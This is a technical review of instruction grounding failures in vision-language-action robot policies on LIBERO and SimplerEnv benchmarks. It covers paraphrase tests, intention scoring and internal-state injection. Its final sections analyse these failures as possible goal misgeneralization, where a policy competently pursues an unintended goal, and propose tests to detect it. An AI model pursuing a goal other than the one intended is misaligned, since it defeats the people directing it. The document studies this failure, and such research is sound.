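Zhang and colleagues repeated the training-free version with π0.5 and confirmed the gain, from 12.3% to 17.9% over three LIBERO-CF suites. But success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%, a decline that Fang and colleagues had not seen in their smaller real-robot tests.

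Guidance did not help overall when objects had moved. With the alphabet soup in a new place, it reduced correct first grasps from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the others landed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's usual place. The difference between aₗ and a₀ includes every effect of the instruction, so amplifying it can strengthen movement toward a memorized location as well as movement toward the named object.

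Zhang and colleagues amplified only the instruction's effect through the image and removed its direct effect on the action. On LIBERO-CF, this reached 18.2% success, about the same as Fang's training-free method. But on the Object suite with swapped positions, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while Fang's method left it at 16.4%. This suggests that a weak response to language does not fully explain π0.5's failures.

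Fang and colleagues also tried preparing π0.5 for guidance by randomly deleting instructions during fine-tuning, a common technique for image generators. The resulting policy's grounding rate on CF-Spatial was 9.5%, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified policy. They conclude that deleting instructions weakened the policy's use of language. The GR00T fine-tuning also used blank instructions, but it paired them with holding still and did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary requests.

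Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, use nearly the same guidance formula but count higher success with a blank instruction as robustness. Their version raised π0's score in that condition from 25.2% to 63.4%. With a blank instruction, the difference between the formula's two predictions is zero, so guidance alone cannot explain the gain, which presumably comes from some other change in training or testing. Completing a practiced task without an instruction is useful when a command has been garbled, but it is not evidence that the policy understands commands.

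## Choosing the right object and failing to finish

When a robot told to put a carrot on a plate fails, it may have reached for the wrong object, or it may have reached for the carrot and dropped it. The success rate combines these two possibilities:

P(success) = P(right object) · P(finishes | right object).

A 50% success rate could mean that the robot always chose the right object but fumbled half the time, or that it chose the wrong object half the time and otherwise succeeded. Only wrong choices suggest that the robot misunderstood the instruction. LIBERO-CF's grounding rate and the INT-ACT benchmark offer two ways to distinguish these failures.

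### INT-ACT: scoring the reach and the result

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands four simulated tasks for the WidowX arm into a suite of 50. Ten groups of new tasks change the objects, the wording or the clutter. Each policy gets 72 rollouts per task, scored separately for intention, grasping the right object and completing the task. A rollout scores for intention if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment.

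The policies include π0 and SpatialVLA, both fine-tuned on BridgeData V2, and Magma, which learns from ordinary image-and-text data alongside robot data.

| Intention / success, % | π0 | Magma | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 99 / 48 | 97 / 29 | 100 / 40 |
| New object to move | 94 / 49 | 97 / 25 | 100 / 29 |
| New destination | 100 / 24 | 90 / 28 | 43 / 7 |
| Both new | 85 / 22 | 94 / 23 | 18 / 3 |
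| Familiar objects in a new pairing | 93 / 40 | 83 / 21 | 94 / 21 |
| Different verb | 89 / 39 | 91 / 27 | 52 / 29 |
| Object described by appearance | 96 / 43 | 92 / 25 | 71 / 40 |
| Instruction with a "not" | 72 / 22 | 79 / 14 | 72 / 23 |
| Distractors | 83 / 25 | 84 / 18 | 62 / 19 |
| Common-sense description | 90 / 26 | 87 / 18 | 91 / 23 |
| Common-sense description and distractors | 39 / 11 | 56 / 13 | 51 / 8 |

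The INT-ACT team concludes that VLAs in unfamiliar conditions still approach the right object but often fail to finish the task. However, the gap between how often they approach the right object and how often they finish is about as wide in familiar conditions. For π0 it is 51 points on the unchanged tasks and 54 over the whole suite, and for Magma and SpatialVLA it is wider on the unchanged tasks. Most of the gap therefore reflects poor execution in general. Unfamiliar conditions make execution somewhat worse, since π0 finished 48% of the unchanged tasks in which it approached the right object, compared with 36% over the suite.

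The high intention scores are also weak evidence that the policies follow instructions. The original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy that ignored the instruction and reached for the loose object would score close to 100%. Even Octo Base, which completed only 8% of the unchanged tasks, came within 5 cm of the right object in 75% of rollouts. Intention scores are more informative in the last row of the table, where other objects are present and the instruction describes the target indirectly, and they fall to between 39% and 56%.

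An object that matches one word of the instruction can apparently draw the arm away from the object the whole phrase describes. When the instruction described the carrot as a rabbit's favorite vegetable and a toy bunny stood nearby, the policies disturbed the wrong object much more often than with either the bunny or the description alone. All of them also often made mistakes when they had to move a box of orange juice with an orange beside it.

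Scoring intention can also reveal changes that don't appear in success rates. When "not" was added to the instruction, the share of rollouts in which SpatialVLA approached the right object fell from 100% to 71.9%, while its success rate stayed at 22.9%.

### Knowledge that does not reach the arm

The INT-ACT team also argues that fine-tuning on actions can erode the abilities of the underlying vision-language model. They showed PaliGemma, the model π0 is built on, the first image from some carrot and spoon tasks and asked it about the reworded instructions. PaliGemma made some mistakes but understood many of the descriptions, including the rabbit description that had misled π0.

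This is weak evidence of erosion because it compares answering a question with moving an arm, on a handful of examples. The knowledge may still be in the fine-tuned network without influencing the actions. The Toyota Research Institute study of co-training is better evidence.

Another experiment suggests that training can affect the reach differently from the rest of the movement. After fine-tuning with paraphrased instructions, π0 approached the right object in 98.6% of rollouts whether or not the verb had changed, but its success rate fell from 56.6% to 45.1% with the new verbs.

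### How well SimplerEnv matches real robots

INT-ACT runs in SimplerEnv, a simulator for testing policies trained on real robot data. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the simulator's movement and images match reality. They replayed recorded actions on the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until the gripper followed the recorded path. They also placed the simulated arm and objects over a photograph of the real background, then copied real colors and textures onto the arm and objects.

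They then ran the same policies in the simulator and on real robots. For six checkpoints on Google's robot, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92 over three kinds of task. To measure ranking errors, they found, for each policy, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. These gaps averaged 5.6 percentage points, so the simulator mostly misranked policies with similar real success rates.

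The evidence is thinner for the WidowX arm used in INT-ACT. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on all but one task, but the comparison included only RT-1-X and two sizes of Octo, and a random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six. The simulated arm's appearance can also affect success rates a great deal. On Google's robot, Octo Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colors but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one adjusted set of colors.

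Li and colleagues designed SimplerEnv to rank policies, and they do not expect it to reproduce real success rates. INT-ACT's gap between intention and success depends on the success rates themselves, so the simulator may have caused some of the fumbled grasps. INT-ACT has no real-robot trials to show how many.

### Four thousand paraphrases

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of instructions. They used a language model to write 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, where the scene gives no clue to the task. Some paraphrases change how the instruction names the object, some change how it expresses the action, and most change both. Fifteen people checked a sample of 205, and a majority accepted all but one as equivalent to the original.

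| Success rate, % | Original wording | Paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language model frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 |

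Replacing the object's name lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 points depending on the model. Each object has only one name in LIBERO-Goal, so the policies had no practice with alternatives. Kim and colleagues report success rates of 91% for "carefully turn on the stove", 72% for "turn on the range" and 33% for "Is the range hot yet?" Many people would answer that last question instead of turning on the stove, so the hardest paraphrases also test whether a policy can recognize an indirect request.

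The version of π0.5 fine-tuned with its vision-language model frozen lost more performance than the ordinary version when instructions used synonyms, even though freezing might be expected to preserve the model's knowledge of them. The frozen version also did much worse with the original wording, so it may have learned the tasks less well.

Kim and colleagues attribute 80% to 96% of the failures to misidentifying the task. They compared the gripper's path in each failed rollout with the average successful path, and counted the failure as a misidentification if its path was farther from that average than any successful rollout's. But this measure doesn't record which object the gripper approached, so it could also count an arm that reaches for the right bowl, misses it and wanders until the timeout.

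### Why rewording sometimes hardly matters

Paraphrases lowered π0.5's success on Goal by less than two points in the corrected LIBERO-PRO tests, but by 26 points on the same ten tasks in LIBERO-Para. The kind of paraphrase probably explains most of the difference. LIBERO-PRO uses synonyms such as "grab" for "pick up", while most of LIBERO-Para's paraphrases also change how the instruction names the object.

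*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives examples of varied instructions for one LIBERO-Spatial task. They rearrange the sentence, replace the verb or add a typo, but all keep the words "black bowl" and "plate", so a policy that relied on those nouns could handle all of them.

Results also depend on which tasks are tested. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) removed the phrase that says which bowl to take from the ten Spatial instructions. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did about as well as before on five tasks, somewhat worse on one, and succeeded in at most 20% of rollouts on the other four. On those four, changing the verb, word order or relation words while keeping the nouns left success at 98% to 99%. OpenVLA-OFT lost little in LIBERO-Plus for a similar reason, since the scene alone was often enough to identify the task.

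Models also differ on the same paraphrases, with success on LIBERO-Para ranging from 51% to 82% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026). The model with the best overall score on LIBERO-Plus came only fourth on LIBERO-Para. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports 81.1% success and a drop of only 10.3 points for a 0.25-billion-parameter model, but it ran each paraphrase once instead of five times.

Training on varied wording helps a policy handle reworded instructions. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small model trained on 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Without the paraphrases, its score on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while its scores on the other six kinds of change stayed the same.

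### The right bowl, but an unfinished task

Kurihara and Sunamoto then studied two of the Spatial tasks in detail. Both use the same scene, with one bowl on the stove and another on a wooden cabinet, and their instructions differ only in which landmark they name. The researchers replaced the landmark's name with synonyms absent from the training instructions, such as "hob" or "sideboard", and with made-up words. They counted a bowl as approached if the gripper came within 10 cm of it.

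| Rollouts, % | Stove: approached right bowl | Stove: completed | Cabinet: approached right bowl | Cabinet: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Five synonyms | 95 | 90 | 89 | 68 |
| Three made-up words | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Landmark phrase removed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The contrast with made-up words shows that the synonyms' meaning affected where the arm went. When the instruction used a synonym for the other landmark, the arm went to the other bowl in 91 of 100 rollouts. But with the cabinet synonyms, the robot often failed to finish the task. Of the 81 failures, 54 came after the gripper had approached the right bowl, and none involved the other bowl.

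GR00T's vision-language model produces a vector for each piece of the image and instruction. A component called the connector mixes these vectors and passes them to the network that generates actions. To find where these failures could be corrected, the experimenters took the five synonyms with the lowest success and replaced each one's vectors with those of the original word during rollouts. Doing this before the connector raised completion from 63% to 98%, and doing it afterward raised it to 87%.

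The connector also spreads information about the target to the vectors for the image and the rest of the instruction. Swapping in the other landmark's vectors before the connector sent the arm to the other bowl in all 100 rollouts. Making the same swap after the connector sent it there only once, because the remaining vectors by then carried enough information to keep the arm on its original course.

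Fine-tuning with a few alternative landmark words repaired the fault. For four synonyms still absent from the training data, completion of the cabinet task rose from about 63% to 99%. Training only the connector, with the vision-language model unchanged, worked just as well. However, copying the retrained weights from outside the connector into an unrepaired policy recovered about 70% of the gain, so the connector is a good place to repair the fault but not the only one. Kurihara and Sunamoto do not establish where the fault originates.

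A plausible explanation is that the action generator uses the instruction throughout the movement. An unfamiliar word may be close enough to the familiar one for the policy to select a bowl but different enough to disrupt the grasp. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that on LIBERO-Goal, the language part of the network retains the correct task information but the action part mishandles it, which is consistent with this explanation.

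### Advice about how to move

If unfamiliar words disturb movement, adding helpful advice could make a robot perform worse. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested this in October with five VLAs in SimplerEnv. They collected failed rollouts, had a vision-language model write a correction for each, and ran the policy again from the same start with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they tried giving the opposite advice and retrying with the original instruction and new random noise.

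For π0, the correction recovered 17.3% of the failures, the opposite advice 11.3% and the plain retry 36.1%. The retry did best for all five models, but the comparison somewhat favors it because the corrected rollouts reused the random noise from the failed attempts. Comparing the correction with the opposite advice is fairer, and that difference was not statistically significant for any model.

In another test, a second model watched the robot and gave advice during the task. Constant advice lowered success by 12 to 17 points for every policy. Advice given only after an apparent failure changed success by between −4 and +2 points. Some of the advice may have been wrong. The policies had also learned from episodes with a single instruction each, which gave them little training in connecting advice with particular movements.

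Park and colleagues therefore retrained the policies with descriptions of each part of the movement. They then compared the path each policy took when given a correction with the path it took when given the opposite correction. The paths differed in the stated direction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for policies retrained without the descriptions and 50% expected by chance. Success rates did not consistently improve.

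The retrained policies also failed when the advice went beyond simple directions. When told to grasp a carrot by its green or orange end, they used the named end in 35% of their successful rollouts, below the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored the advice. When told to avoid an invisible barrier on one side, they crossed it in every successful rollout. A policy could pursue the right goal without understanding such advice, so these failures are stronger evidence about its vocabulary than about its goals.

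### Is a reach evidence of a goal?

The answer depends partly on how close counts as a reach. Kurihara and Sunamoto repeated their count for the cabinet task at three distances:

| Distance from the bowl | Approached with a synonym, % | Approached with a made-up word, % | Synonym approaches minus completions, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 62 | 1 | −5 |
| 10 cm | 89 | 3 | 22 |
| 15 cm | 100 | 45 | 32 |

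With a 6 cm threshold for counting an approach, the robot appears to complete the task more often than it approaches the bowl. That threshold must miss some real grasps, presumably because the arm holds the rim while the software measures from another point on the bowl. With a 15 cm threshold, the robot appears to approach the bowl almost half the time even when the instruction uses made-up words. The gap between choosing and finishing can therefore be large, small or negative in the same rollouts, depending on the threshold. The evidence that the robot chooses the right object is more secure, because at every threshold it approaches the bowl far more often with synonyms than with made-up words.

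Reaching for the right object is also weak evidence of a correct choice if the arm tends to go there anyway. In another Spatial task, the instruction asks for the bowl next to the ramekin. When synonyms replaced "ramekin", GR00T came within 10 cm of that bowl in 90% of rollouts but completed the task in only 13%. This gap doesn't establish that GR00T chose correctly and then failed to finish, because the arm also came that close in 71% of rollouts with the landmark phrase removed. Made-up words also led to more completed tasks than the synonyms did.

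The stove and cabinet tests avoid this problem, since the arm rarely approached either bowl without a meaningful landmark word in the instruction. They are good evidence that the policy uses the instruction's meaning to select the target. But the bowls stayed in their usual areas, so the policy could still be using the instruction to look up a memorized movement. If it matched "hob" to "stove" and then performed the practiced stove movement, it would reach the same bowl. A test that used a synonym and also moved the bowl would distinguish these explanations.

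Even a grounded reach is only the first step in pursuing a goal. If the goal is to put a bowl on a plate, a robot pursuing it should go back for the bowl if it slips out of the gripper. INT-ACT's intention score and the landmark study's approach count do not measure whether the robot goes back, because it can satisfy either one by passing close to the object once.

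## What a policy does when it fails: familiar trajectories or another goal

A robot can approach the right bowl and then do something other than the requested task, so someone has to watch the whole rollout to learn what it did. Chen and colleagues watched 381 rollouts of π0.5 on modified LIBERO tasks. The robot carried out the source task in 200 rollouts, another demonstrated task in 59, and a mixture of practiced movements in 5. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 101 and moved without any recognizable pattern in 16.

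One account of these failures, *instruction-action binding*, is that the instruction selects a familiar family of trajectories, and camera feedback then adjusts the motion without changing which family is used. Another account, from AI safety research, is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal. Both accounts fit a robot that neatly puts away the bowl when asked to put away the plate. They differ on what the robot would do if its practiced motion stopped working.

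### Labeling the rollouts

Chen and colleagues used the official π0.5 checkpoint, which was fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites, and changed its tasks in 14 ways. An annotator compared each video with the source task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks, then chose one of seven labels: clear source task, approximate source task, clear requested task, approximate requested task, another demonstrated task, a mixture, or a collapse with no coherent trajectory. The table combines the clear and approximate labels for each task.

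| Suite and change | Rollouts | Source task | Another task | Mixture | Followed change | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal: only the first step requested | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
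| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: another task's instruction | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Object: target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: swapped and moved | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new location, described in new words | 60 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
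| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Familiar behavior makes up 69% of the total, but this share depends on the mix of changes. It rises to 87% without the 90 rollouts in the 10 cm shift and reworded location rows, where the familiar behavior can still be correct. Neither figure is a general estimate of how often π0.5 falls back on familiar behavior, because the team chose the changes and adjusted or dropped some cases by hand to keep the scenes workable. Each altered task also has several rollouts, so the 381 rollouts contain less information than the same number of independent ones would.

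A second annotator labeled 117 of the rollouts independently. On the basic question of whether the robot did something familiar or followed the change, the two agreed 90.6% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is 0.78, which implies chance agreement of about 58%. On the full set of seven labels, the annotators agreed 73.5% of the time and κ was 0.61. The total of 264 familiar rollouts is therefore more reliable than the breakdown into source tasks, other tasks and mixtures.

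An automatic check supports that division for the Goal suite. For each of 99 rollouts labeled as the source task or another task, the team found the demonstration with the nearest path. When the check compared the paths of the gripper and the objects, aligning motions performed at different speeds, the nearest demonstration belonged to the labeled task in 87 rollouts. A simpler comparison of gripper motion matched the label in 83, while picking one of the ten tasks at random would match in about 10. However, every rollout has a nearest demonstration, even if it is far away, so the check doesn't show that the robot closely copied one.

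The simulator's own success predicates show, without human annotation, that the robot usually still completed the source task when the instruction no longer specified it. It did so in 28 of 33 rollouts after a change of verb in Goal and in 29 of 30 after a change of destination in Spatial.

### When the instruction selects the wrong task

The Goal results count against the idea that the policy picks a trajectory by recognizing the scene, because all ten Goal tasks share one scene. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The new words affected its behavior but led it to the wrong task.

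The other suites are less informative about this. When given a new destination in Spatial, π0.5 repeated the source task in all 30 rollouts. A scene-keyed lookup would produce this result, but so would an instruction-keyed lookup if the altered instruction were still closest to the source instruction. The clearest mixtures come from the Long suite. In one, the robot completed a segment of one demonstrated task and then began a segment of another, although the instruction called for a new combination of two objects.

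NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly on the same 381 changes. It did something familiar in 73% of rollouts, followed the change in 14% and collapsed in 13%. It was worse than π0.5 on Goal, where it followed the change in 1 of 120 rollouts and collapsed in 33. On Long it never followed the change. The two policies generate actions with different components, so the pattern isn't specific to one design. But both use flow matching and learned these tasks from LIBERO demonstrations, so the cause could be the training method or the data.

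### Tracking the wrong object

A policy that repeats a practiced task might be replaying stored coordinates. Chen and colleagues tested this in the Object suite. They made two changes and left the instruction alone:

1. They swapped the named item with another item, so that the wrong item stood in the usual pickup place.
2. They then moved this wrong item 10 cm.

In all nine rollouts, the robot picked up an item that the instruction didn't name, adjusting smoothly to the item's displaced position. A robot that was replaying fixed coordinates or had stopped using its cameras would have closed its gripper where the item used to be.

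When the correct item was moved 10 cm and nothing was swapped, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. In the stress test, however, the policy also tracked whatever object was in the usual area, so visual tracking is not evidence that a policy has identified its target.

Nine rollouts is a small sample, and nine out of nine is compatible with a true rate of about two in three. The result agrees with the larger experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which π0.5 usually reached for the requested object's old location. The result may not hold for every VLA. In the Object suite, 58 of GR00T's 69 rollouts were labeled familiar, but only 39 of the 69 involved a swap. At least 19 of the other 30, in which the target was slightly moved, must therefore have been labeled familiar, compared with 4 for π0.5. GR00T seems to track displaced objects much less well than π0.5 does.

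### Reading the choice from the network's internal state

π0.5's action expert gets its information about the images and instruction from vectors, called keys and values, that the vision-language model computes. If the instruction selects a practiced task, these vectors should resemble the ones that the practiced task produces. Chen and colleagues looked for this resemblance in 45 Goal rollouts in which the robot had done another demonstrated task.

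For each rollout, the researchers held the starting image fixed and computed the network's state vectors for the altered instruction and for each of the ten practiced instructions. They then ranked the practiced instructions by how close their vectors were to those of the altered one. The task the robot carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Guessing would rank it first about 4 or 5 times. A comparison based only on shared words ranked it first 22 times, so the network's state contains information about the coming behavior beyond the wording of the instruction.

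This ranking measures k(ℓ), the nearest demonstrated instruction in the instruction-keyed lookup, almost directly. But the team selected these rollouts because the robot had done another practiced task, and they do not report the same ranking for rollouts in which it followed the altered instruction. If an altered instruction is also close to a practiced one when the policy follows it, the ranking doesn't explain the failures.

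### Replacing the internal state

A correlation cannot show that the state controls the arm, so the team also intervened on the state directly. In one experiment, they kept the image fixed and replaced the state with each practiced instruction's vectors for a single prediction. The resulting change in the predicted motion pointed partly toward the substituted task's demonstration, with an average cosine of 0.44 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.18 for the other tasks.

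The main experiment replaced the state throughout a rollout. The team tested all 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target also appeared in the first task's scene. They ran the first task with its normal scene and instruction, but at every step the action expert received vectors computed from the second task's opening image and instruction. They ran four such rollouts for each pair, and four controls that kept the first task's state.

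| Rollouts | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended nearer the injected task's object, with injection | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| Ended nearer that object, control | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the source task, with injection | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the source task, control | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Completed the injected task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The result shows that this state influences where the arm goes, but not that the state represents a goal. A state that encoded only "reach toward the front left" could redirect the arm in the same way as one that encoded "put the butter in the basket".

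The policy finished no tasks, but that doesn't settle the question either. The injected vectors came from a single opening image, so the action expert had no updated view of the arm or the objects. Even a policy with the right goal would struggle to grasp anything under those conditions.

The controls are also rather weak, because any disturbance that kept the arm away from the source object could sometimes leave it closer to the other object. Injecting the frozen state of a third task would show how often that happens. The single-prediction experiment partly addresses this objection, because the direction of the change in that experiment depended on which task the team substituted.

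Most pairs gave all-or-nothing results. For π0.5, injection redirected the arm in all four rollouts for 25 pairs and in none for 21. One possible reason is that the injected image shows the target where it stood in its own demonstrations, which may not be where it stands in the source scene. If the arm went to the position shown in the image, it would succeed only for pairs where the two positions match. With GR00T, injection never worked for 19 pairs, and 14 of those also never worked with π0.5. This overlap is consistent with an explanation based on the scenes, though Chen and colleagues do not report testing one.

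The injected state combines words with an image, so the experiment can't show which of them redirected the arm. A smaller test on recorded frames from a real robot separates them. Replacing only the instruction's contribution changed the target of the predicted motion in about three-quarters of 48 cases, and replacing only the image's contribution changed it in about one-fifth. Three versions of π0.5 with different training showed the same pattern. The words therefore mainly determined the target in these frames. This is consistent with binding, but a policy that follows instructions properly would also change its target when the words change.

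### Do robot policies store a lookup table?

He et al. (2025) proposed a stronger version of the idea that a policy retrieves familiar trajectories. In their account, a diffusion policy, which generates actions from noise much as π0 does, in effect memorizes a lookup table. It matches the current camera images to the closest training images and outputs the action sequence that went with them. They consider this an advantage when demonstrations are few, because the robot can keep looking up actions as the scene changes without having to invent any.

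Their evidence comes from the cup-grasping policy with 30 demonstrations, which reproduced a neighboring demonstration when the cup stood between two training positions. They measured the resemblance with a similarity score:

S = 1 − d(new, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest).

If two neighboring demonstrations are 6 cm apart, a motion halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that stays within 3 mm of the nearer one scores at least 0.95.

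Scores stayed near 1 even when the team replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, meaning that the policy still produced something very close to a demonstrated sequence. With unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two sequences. The score measures only resemblance to demonstrated sequences, so a high score does not mean that a sequence was useful for grasping the cup.

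They then built an explicit table. A small network converts the camera images into a short list of numbers, finds the most similar stored entry and returns its actions. On the real robot, both the table and the diffusion policy succeeded from all the training positions. The table needed about 0.009 seconds per prediction instead of 2.65, and 45.5 megabytes of memory instead of 5.3 gigabytes. It can also flag an image that is too far from every stored one, which the diffusion policy could not do.

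The lookup table's success proves that a lookup is enough for this task, but not that the diffusion policy contains one. The evidence for that is the similarity scores, which depend on how far apart the demonstrations are. When demonstrations are closer together, the same small deviation produces a lower score, so scores from 30 cup positions can't be compared directly with scores from a large robot dataset.

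Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest is *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of why policies that generate actions from noise work well. It compared them with regression policies, which predict a single action, across 28 benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two performed about equally on most tasks, and generating from noise helped mainly when the task required high precision. The comparison included π0 fine-tuned on all 130 LIBERO tasks, so π0's success there does not seem to depend on sampling from noise.

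In the lookup account of He and colleagues, a diffusion policy's behavior varies because of slight randomness in which stored sequence it retrieves. If so, repeated samples from an ambiguous state should fall into separate groups, one for each retrieved sequence. Pan and colleagues drew many samples from ambiguous states, such as one where going left or right around an object would work equally well, and found a single group each time. Averaging 64 samples also barely hurt performance. On a precise tool-hanging task, for example, success was 76% with the average and 80% with ordinary sampling. Both results count against random retrieval of different sequences, but they are consistent with a table that always returns the same sequence for a given image.

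Pan and colleagues offer another explanation for fluent behavior with unfamiliar images. They find that policies that refine an action in several steps and are trained with some noise tend to produce plausible actions even for unfamiliar observations. Such a policy could respond to a picture of a cat with a motion that resembles the demonstrations without retrieving any particular one.

### From one cup to language-conditioned policies

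The strict lookup account doesn't fully apply to VLAs. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the ICLR 2026 version of the cup study, trained three policies on the same data. The diffusion policy again memorized actions. ACT, a smaller policy that predicts action chunks, blended demonstrated actions but handled unfamiliar conditions poorly. GR00T, which had extensive pretraining, also blended actions but handled unfamiliar conditions well. In their conference slides, He and colleagues add that GR00T both blended and memorized actions in those conditions.

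GR00T can blend actions and still fail as it did in the LIBERO experiments. The cup study has one task and tests whether the policy can produce a new reach, while the LIBERO rollouts test which task the policy selects. A robot could form a new path between two demonstrated ones and follow it to the wrong object.

During ordinary LIBERO rollouts, Grachev and colleagues compared each VLA's next action chunk with a prediction from their lookup policy, which averaged the actions that followed the eight most similar moments in demonstrations of the same task. They measured agreement with R², where 1 means the lookup predicts the actions perfectly. R² was 0.78 for human demonstrations left out of the lookup's memory. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for eight VLAs, five of which agreed with the lookup more closely than the held-out demonstrations did.

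This closeness is weaker evidence of retrieval than it may seem. In an unchanged LIBERO task, the correct action is close to the demonstrated one, so a grounded policy would also stay close to it. Human operators also vary between attempts, and a trained network smooths out much of that variation. Its output should therefore be nearer to an average of several demonstrations than a single new demonstration is, whether or not it retrieves anything.

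The lookup succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts when it averaged 13 demonstrations, compared with 78.6% when it replayed only the nearest one. If VLAs do something similar, they needn't reproduce any single trajectory, so the finding that GR00T blends actions would be consistent with lookup.

On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, the lookup succeeded in 82.4% of rollouts, a higher rate than seven of the nine VLAs compared. But those variants largely preserve the movements in the demonstrations. Grachev and colleagues caution that a lookup cannot go beyond what it has stored, and they leave new object placements for future work. Their results therefore do not yet include the most relevant comparison here, between a lookup's failures and a VLA's failures after objects swap places.

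### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways that agents trained to maximize a reward can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this can happen when the training environments are not varied enough, or when another goal is correlated with the intended one during training but not afterward.

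LIBERO meets both conditions. During training, "put the named item in the basket" and "put the item from the usual place in the basket" require the same actions. They require different actions once the named item swaps places with another. In the stress test, the robot then appears to pursue the second goal competently, since it finds the item in the usual place, adjusts to its displacement and picks it up.

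The concept of goal misgeneralization needs some adapting here, because most VLAs learn by imitation and receive no reward. The success predicate can stand in for the reward when judging a rollout, but it plays no part in training. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it minimizes the worst expected regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable one. Imitation training similarly minimizes the average error over the demonstrations, so it does not penalize a wrong choice in a situation that never appears in them.

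*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), drawing on Langosco's team and on Shah and colleagues, classifies a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy competently advances a high-level goal. By that standard, the 16 collapsed rollouts are capability failures, while the 29 completed placements at the old destination are good candidates for goal misgeneralization. The mixtures are harder to classify because a robot that does part of one task and then part of another is not obviously pursuing any single goal.

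If goal misgeneralization is defined only by behavior, it and binding can both describe the same rollout, because a policy that retrieves the source task and carries it out well behaves as if it had the source task's goal. The two explanations conflict only if "goal" means something that would lead the policy to choose new actions when the old ones no longer work.

A robot that retrieves familiar motions is limited to situations where those motions work, but one that pursues a wrong goal would get better at achieving it as its other abilities improved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a planner that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions reduce clumsy failures, but they also help the planner reach the wrong outcome if the scores favor it.

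### Tests that could separate the two

To tell the accounts apart, a tester needs a situation where continuing the practiced motion and achieving its result require different actions. The table lists each account's predictions for a robot that has started the wrong task.

| Situation | Retrieval with camera feedback | Pursuit of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the usual reach | Repeats the reach or stalls | Tries another route |
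| The object slips in a way that no demonstration includes | Continues the sequence or stalls | Goes back for the object |
| Someone moves the wrong object across the table during the rollout | Continues to the usual area | Follows the object |
| The wrong task is already complete at the start | Performs the motions anyway | Has nothing left to do |

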